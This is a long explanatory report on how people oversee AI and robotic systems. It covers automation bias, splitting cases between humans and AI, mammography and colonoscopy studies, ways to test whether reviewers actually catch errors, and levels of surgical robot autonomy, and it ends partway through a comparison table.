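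Explanations may work better when people also find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and identified this combination as promising, though few experiments had tried it. A reviewer who sees how the machine reached its answer can learn from feedback when that kind of answer is wrong. The winners of the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had plenty of feedback on their engines, while a bail judge who jails someone gets no feedback on whether that decision was right.

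### Deciding who takes which case

People and machines can divide the cases between them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and the other 200 are difficult. The machine is right on 97% of the routine cases and 60% of the difficult ones, while a person is right on 90% and 75%. The machine alone gets 896 right and the person alone gets 870. If the machine takes the routine cases and the person takes the difficult ones, they get 926 right, and the person handles only a fifth of the cases.

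One way to divide cases between people and machines is called learning to defer. Computer scientists train a program to predict whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right about each case, and to assign the case accordingly. The program may leave a case with the machine even when the machine is unsure, because a person may be more likely to get it wrong. Training the program therefore requires records of how both people and the machine perform.

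*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a simple way to divide work between people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. About 1,500 people classified statements as true or false after seeing the probability that each was true. These probabilities came from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and the researchers had adjusted them so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

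When GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, it was no better than a coin toss, but the participants were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better by copying it. The best rule was to let people decide when GPT-4o's probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and otherwise let the AI decide. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of other arrangements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
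|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% |

In a second experiment, the researchers tested every arrangement in the table except the AI alone, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of these figures. Dividing the cases between people and the AI did better than having people use the AI on all of them. Once the researchers had divided the cases, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference. The radiology experiment led to a similar conclusion, that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

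The participants' main mistake was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain.

The gain from dividing the work was only about two points over the AI alone, and it seems to be shrinking. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so some of their advantage probably came from access to information. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule still sent some statements to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

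A rule based on the machine's confidence also fails when the machine is confidently wrong. For example, it would have kept KataGo's ring positions away from a human player who could see the danger. An organisation can partly guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the cases in which the machine is confident.

Dividing the cases can also change how people work. Someone who receives only difficult cases may become more careful, or may tire and lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. These effects seem to have been small in the second fact-checking experiment, but its participants were paid volunteers doing a short task, while a radiologist might work under the same rule for years.

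### Breast screening in Sweden

The large Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of dividing work between AI and radiologists with real patients. Normally, two radiologists read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, an AI system first scored each image for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that images with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The radiologists could also use the AI to help find suspicious areas. A person still read every image, but about 90% of examinations needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

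Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. AI screening also cut the number of readings by 44% and did not significantly increase false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is a more telling measure. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

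| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The evidence for a rise in the share of cancers found is statistically stronger. Screening at least as well with little more than half the readings is a substantial benefit in itself, because it frees radiologists for other work.

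MASAI can't show whether the sorting or the help with finding suspicious areas did more good, because the women in the AI group had both. It also can't show complementarity, because it had no AI-only group. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, did assess the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%, and that one radiologist working with the AI found 104% as many. The ranges overlap, so the radiologist could have helped find anywhere from no extra cancers to a useful number of them.

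## How a reviewer becomes a rubber stamp

A reviewer who starts out checking every recommendation can end up approving them all without checking. That may be sensible when the machine is nearly always right, but reviewers also stop checking because they trust the machine over other evidence, have too little time, see only part of the relevant information, lose the skill to judge, or fear blame for disagreeing. The remedy depends on the cause, so extra time won't help a doctor who has forgotten how to find a tumour unaided.

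### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

In a flight simulator study, psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots a computer message reporting an engine fire while the other instruments indicated a healthy engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

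In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem visible on the gauges, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

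Radiologists make similar mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. To build trust, they made the first ten correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports how many images each group rated correctly.

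| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be and no patient's health was at stake. The radiologists also never rated the images without a suggestion, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions improving their ratings.

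Experience protected reviewers more in some other experiments. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called clear fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI nearly halved the accuracy of junior trainees on images of cancers, while advanced trainees did as well as before.

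Human advice may mislead people as easily as machine advice does. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and did about equally badly in both cases.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations will make 5 good overrides and about 20 bad ones. If the reviewer finds out how these cases ended, they will learn that about four out of five of their overrides were mistaken, but they may never hear about the 5 errors they missed.

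The natural response is to stop objecting. That is correct if all errors do equal harm, but not if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as overruling a good one.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

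Reliable machines seem to have the same effect on their supervisors. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Software that sorts cases may also shift reviewers' standards. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for raising an alarm if AI gives them a list with an unusually high share of cancers.

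### Too many cases and too little time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton study, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult GPT-4o, a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about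 half of its answers were wrong.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But it did not make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers. They did so 72% of the time with the limit and 75% of the time without it, so most people accepted the wrong answers even when they had plenty of time to check.

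Real reviewers may have far less than 30 seconds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged treatments that did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and doctors could then reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

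Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine care and that the reviews didn't stop anyone from getting care because they took place after treatment. The average review time doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, but a doctor who never opens the file can't tell a mistaken rejection from a justified one.

### Seeing only what the machine selects

A reviewer can do excellent work on every case they see and still miss many of the machine's errors. Suppose software screens 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour, and sends 300 scans to a doctor, including 70 of those with tumours. Even a perfect doctor will miss the other 30 because they never see those scans. An audit of the 300 scans they did see would find no mistakes in their work.

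American hospitals had a problem like this with the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked 38,455 hospital stays and, as Sánchez reports, found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even a doctor who handled every alert perfectly would have had to find most cases without it. Doctors would probably notice many of the false alarms, but because they saw one patient at a time, they could not easily tell how often the model missed a case.

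Software can narrow a reviewer's attention even when the reviewer sees everything. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. But it suggests that readers took the lack of a mark as a sign that an area was safe.

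### Losing the skill to check

Checking a machine takes skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in 1983 about workers who supervised automated industrial plants. Workers usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires the most skill, but after months of watching a machine they are out of practice. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors might never get that chance.

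The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

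The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so the doctors may have mainly missed less dangerous growths.

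The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

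A Norwegian trial supports Osmani's explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
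|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline may be temporary. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, a habit that could persist on days without it.

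AI might help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

A loss of skill may matter little if the AI is always available and reliable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes dangerous if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate measurements of doctors'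 performance with and without it.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors who use AI on some days become worse on the days without it, trials that compare the two kinds of day will exaggerate how much the AI helps.

### Who gets the blame

Doctors, like bail judges, may feel safer agreeing with a machine because they can point to its advice later. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says doctors might see agreeing with the AI as less risky than having to defend a decision to overrule it.

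For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor had received treatment advice from an AI and the patient had been harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

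The experiment suggests that a doctor who is unsure about a routine recommendation has a personal reason to accept it, though the doctor may still be liable if it is wrong.

### People who trust the machine too little

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Those who had watched a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

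Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features that were partly or completely hidden. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then usually saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

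People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it more appropriately.

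The figures support only part of this. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so a low rate of changing answers could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. There is some evidence of good judgement, since among people who had done badly in practice rounds, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both factual questions about AI right.

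Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They counted right and wrong decisions on the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but both groups rejected right advice in about 45%. On this task, aversion to the AI's advice caused far more errors than automation bias.

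Warnings about automation bias could make this problem worse. A reviewer who is told only that machines make mistakes may become more suspicious of every recommendation, which would raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate.

### Telling warranted trust from a rubber stamp

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how many errors they catch. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve 99%. The careful reviewer overrides 80 of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones, while the careless reviewer overrides 100 at random, of which about one will be wrong.

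An organisation can tell the careful reviewer from the careless one with seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and slips into the queue. Out of 50, the careful reviewer should catch about 40 and the careless one probably none or one. Even 50 seeded errors give only a rough estimate, since a score of 40 would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

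Errors seeded to test reviewers have to resemble the machine's real ones, or the test will measure how well reviewers catch mistakes the machine never makes. The organisation should also track how reviewers treat recommendations it knows are right, because someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. And it has to make sure nobody acts on a seeded error that a reviewer approves.

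Another test is to have reviewers record their own decisions on a sample of cases before they see the machine's. If a reviewer disagrees with the machine on 10% of these cases but overrides it on only 1% after seeing its recommendation, the recommendation is changing the reviewer's decisions. That is good if the machine was right in the cases where the reviewer switched, but a warning sign if the reviewer's first decision was right.

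The organisation can also follow up cases where reviewers overrode the machine, as researchers did with bail judges and hiring managers. This measures real decisions, but it can take years, and some outcomes never become known. It also misses errors that reviewers approved, so the organisation needs to follow up a sample of approvals as well.

### What raises catch rates

The evidence that training helps is weak. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but they were also better than the public at identifying aircraft before they saw any advice, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those who received AI advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course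 did not make them immune to bad advice, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has better support. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice. People followed wrong recommendations less often with designs that made them think before accepting the advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. They liked these designs least, which may make the designs hard to keep in use.

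The aircraft experiments fit this finding. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. When the AI was wrong, members of the public followed it about 18% of the time, compared with 80% in the first Wharton experiment. However, the tasks were very different, and the Wharton participants had chosen to ask for help.

Seeded errors might improve reviewers as well as test them, because they make errors less rare. In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The practice mainly made people more willing to report a target, so a reviewer trained this way might also override more correct decisions.

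The third Wharton experiment improved both rates at once. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the results were:

| | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

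Without payment and feedback, the two rates were so close that Shaw and Nave could not rule out chance, so these people were hard to distinguish from a rubber stamp. With both, the catch rate more than doubled, though people still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback had more effect.

A hospital or court can rarely tell a reviewer within seconds whether a decision was right, except when it has deliberately planted an error and so already knows the answer.

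## Surgeon and robot at the operating table

Most surgical robots make no decisions. A surgeon supervising one that does may have to assess its decisions while it carries them out inside a patient, and a cut can't be undone. A judge or radiologist, by contrast, can usually study a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots by level of autonomy, meaning how much of a task the robot decides and performs without a person. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) grades the 49 robots identified among devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

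| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole procedures with little human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a person | 0 |

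The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, is at level 1. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with it in 2025, according to company figures that Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) cite in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The surgeon sits at a console, watches the view from a camera inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. The robot's arms copy those movements, usually on a smaller scale, and stop when the surgeon's hands stop. In this arrangement, called teleoperation, the surgeon interprets the view and chooses what to do. The robot makes no recommendations, so the surgeon has none to override.

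The three level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. With the bone-milling robot, TSolution One, software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy and the surgeon approves it before the robot starts cutting. The surgeon then watches and can intervene only by stopping the robot. This works well for bone because it keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fits during surgery.

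Other researchers grade the same machines differently. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes most commercial systems as level 0. A robot's level is also a weak indicator of danger. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure, so a level 1 robot working beside a major artery could do far more harm than a level 3 robot harvesting hair.

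Asking who does each part of the job tells us more about a surgical robot's autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical standard that splits autonomy into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In the operating room, the questions are who perceives the situation, who chooses the next step, who moves the instruments, and who can stop them in time.

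### Humanoid robots that a surgeon controls

In July 2026, news outlets reported that humanoid robots had performed surgery on live animals. The New York Sun headlined its article *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), but explained in the subheading that surgeons controlled the robots. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reported that in one case two humanoids "finished the operation solo".

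The study itself, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), describes something much closer to a da Vinci operation. The team used a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two pigs at the University of California San Diego. A senior surgeon at a console made every decision and controlled the robot's hands throughout. Doctors placed the ports, the small openings through which the instruments enter the body. A surgeon or surgical trainee stood at the bedside in both operations. A second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside for a short time in the first operation, but a person did most of that work. The team clipped the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot.

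The surgeon controlled the robot for 56 minutes in the operation on the first pig and 32 minutes in the operation on the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, partly because the pigs' breathing moved the ports and the robot's base drifted. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding, which the team controlled.

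In laboratory tests, the humanoid followed a straight line to within 1.3 millimetres but was off by about 10 millimetres on circles. Purpose-built surgical robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre. In a standard exercise of moving pegs between the two sides of a board, thirteen surgeons averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments. The slow hand-held time probably makes the humanoid look better than it should. The exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds, and even senior surgeons averaged 450 by hand, perhaps because they had only about five minutes to practise with the study's jointed instruments.

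The humanoid's potential advantages are its price and its ability to work in ordinary operating rooms with ordinary tools, neither of which requires it to make decisions. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had a similar robot hold the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. They state that the person controlling the robot did the thinking.

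### STAR and the evenness of stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) decides where to place stitches when it sews together two ends of bowel. Uneven stitches can leave gaps that leak. Soft tissue moves and stretches, so a plan made from an earlier scan would soon be wrong. STAR therefore plans its stitches using a camera that combines 3D imaging with near-infrared light to detect markers placed on the tissue. According to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a person approves the plan and the robot then sews by itself.

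STAR operated on four live pigs through small openings in the abdomen. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that it placed the needle more consistently than expert surgeons, with more even spacing between stitches and more even amounts of tissue in each. One would expect this advantage from a machine, and it resembles the one that simple formulas have over inconsistent human judges.

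*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed about 66% of stitches correctly on the first attempt in later live tests. A robot can need several tries at some stitches and still produce even ones, but each extra attempt takes time and may damage tissue. Four pigs are also too few to show whether more even stitches lead to fewer leaks.

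### SRT-H and the choice of the next step

STAR's engineers wrote rules for how it should plan and sew, while SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, learned by imitating people. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the system on eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered in training, and it succeeded on all eight without anyone taking over the controls.

The robot did only one stage of the operation, on gallbladders outside the body, so headlines about a full operation overstated this result. It clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. This stage has 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing the second clip on the left tube.

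SRT-H runs on a da Vinci and consists of two neural networks, one to choose the next step and one to perform it. DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the planner looks at the five most recent camera images. It names the next step in ordinary language and judges whether something has gone wrong.
2. If nothing has, it passes that step to the second network. If something has, it sends a correction instead, such as an instruction to move the right arm to the right.
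3. The second network turns the instruction and the latest images into about two seconds of movement.

The planner's corrections matter because small risks add up over a long procedure. If a robot had a 95% chance of completing each of 17 steps, it would get through all of them only 42% of the time. If it could recover from nine out of ten failures, its chance of finishing would rise to 92%.

To teach SRT-H to recover from mistakes, the researchers put the robot in bad positions, such as just after a missed grab, and recorded people getting it out of them. In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to a single tube. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In tests, the planner chose the right type of correction only 70% of the time, but it issued a new instruction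 every three seconds, so it had chances to fix a wrong choice.

People still loaded new clips and changed the robot's tools, which is normally a nurse's job. In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took about 41% longer. Neither the surgeon nor the robot cut or clipped anything, so that both could work on the same tissue. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that they ran the robot quite slowly so that they could intervene if something went wrong, which means some of the extra time was due to human supervision.

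Eight successes out of eight is a good result, but a robot that failed on one gallbladder in four would still have a 10% chance of achieving it.

### A surgeon chooses the phase

Yee and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a surgeon's movements. They attached sensors to the surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix, or rehearsing its removal, in four rabbits. In 2026 the network controlled two robot arms in operations on four other live rabbits.

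This was shared autonomy, in which a robot and a person each control part of the same task. The surgeon put the instruments in place and handed over control. The robot then had to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring up the second instrument and cut with an electric current. It succeeded in three of the four rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds.

The network received only the last fifth of a second of input, too little to determine which of the four phases the task was in. A second network was meant to identify the phase from camera images, but its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The surgeon therefore supplied the phase by pressing a key. In earlier simulations, the robot reached the appendix and closed its jaws on it without a safety violation in 81% of attempts when given the correct phase, compared with 25%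 when a network trained on video of people operating supplied the phase.

The rabbit robot was therefore more independent than a da Vinci, since no one guided its arms, but less independent than SRT-H, which chose its own next step. With a few key presses, a surgeon watching the screen could supply the judgement the rabbit robot lacked.

The researchers also put five conditions, or gates, on the electric current:

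- The network's signal for current had to exceed a set threshold.
- The network had to request current twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
- The system had to be armed.
- An operator's safety switch had to allow it.

Every time the system logged current flowing under the robot's control, the jaws were closed. But none of the automatic conditions identified the tissue between them, so the surgeon still had to notice if the robot had grasped the wrong thing.

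The operation on the fourth rabbit failed during the handover. The robot's left arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit on its joints stopped it before the network could move it. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation after surgery.

The robot was also gentle on the rabbits' abdominal walls. An instrument should pivot at the port without pushing it sideways, and the system was set to stop if the instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres. The instruments never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres under the network's control, and every breach of the limit that day occurred while a person controlled the arms. The comparison favours the network, because the person had to get the instruments into position. Still, the results show that the machine can be very steady once it has a good starting point.

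The simulations suggest that judging such robots by how closely they imitate surgeons can be misleading. As the researchers let more of the network adapt during training, it predicted the surgeon's recorded movements slightly better, but the share of attempts with a dangerous push against the port rose from 6% to 69%. An average error doesn't show whether small copying errors happened at moments when they could do serious harm.

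### The robot as assistant

A robot can also assist while the surgeon operates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, taught a cheap robot arm to follow a suture, which is an assistant's job. After each stitch, the assistant grabs the loose thread and holds it taut so that it doesn't tangle.

The researchers trained four types of neural network on 160 demonstrations and tested each 20 times on a silicone pad. The networks caught the thread in 50% to 75% of attempts. The best of them then worked with a surgeon and successfully handled 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%.

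The improvement from 75% to 92% came largely from the surgeon. In the first test, a person held the thread still while the robot reached for it unaided. In the second, the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do with human assistants. The two failures were large enough that the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct the robot. The second test had only 25 stitches, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%.

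This arrangement suits human oversight because the surgeon is already looking at the thread, can see at once whether the robot has caught it, and can fix a small miss without stopping. A missed thread usually causes a delay of a few seconds, which is much less serious than the harm a misplaced cut can do.

### An AI agent and a mouse's brain

In an experiment in October 2026, a machine made more of the medical decision but did less of the surgery. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* bases its account on posts by Gabriel Ocana-Santero, head of Exin Therapeutics. His team gave an AI agent a mouse with a form of epilepsy and a list of 19 possible gene therapies. The agent chose a therapy, read scientific papers to decide where in the brain to inject it, calculated the coordinates and controlled a motorised rig that made the injection. It also checked the camera images for bleeding.

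A human surgeon opened the skull because the team thought it unsafe for the agent to do so. A vet approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors.

At one point the software calculated a position of 34 millimetres on a rig that could move only 30, and a safety check blocked the movement. The team reset the reference point and asked the agent to continue, but it declined to make a third attempt. It was right to stop, because someone had moved the rig by hand during a pause and the controller no longer had the needle's correct position. The team had to fix the code.

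Here the machine stopped the people, although oversight is usually planned the other way round. As with the fourth rabbit, the trouble began when control passed between a person and a machine. The mouse recovered well, but it was not yet known whether the treatment reduced its seizures. One mouse is enough to show that an agent can carry out the sequence, but not that it chooses good treatments.

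### How long a surgeon has to step in

| System | Who perceives | Who chooses the next step | Who moves | Who can stop it, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, copying the surgeon | Surgeon, almost at once |
| Humanoid | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, copying the surgeon | Surgeon, after a lag of about 0.16 seconds |
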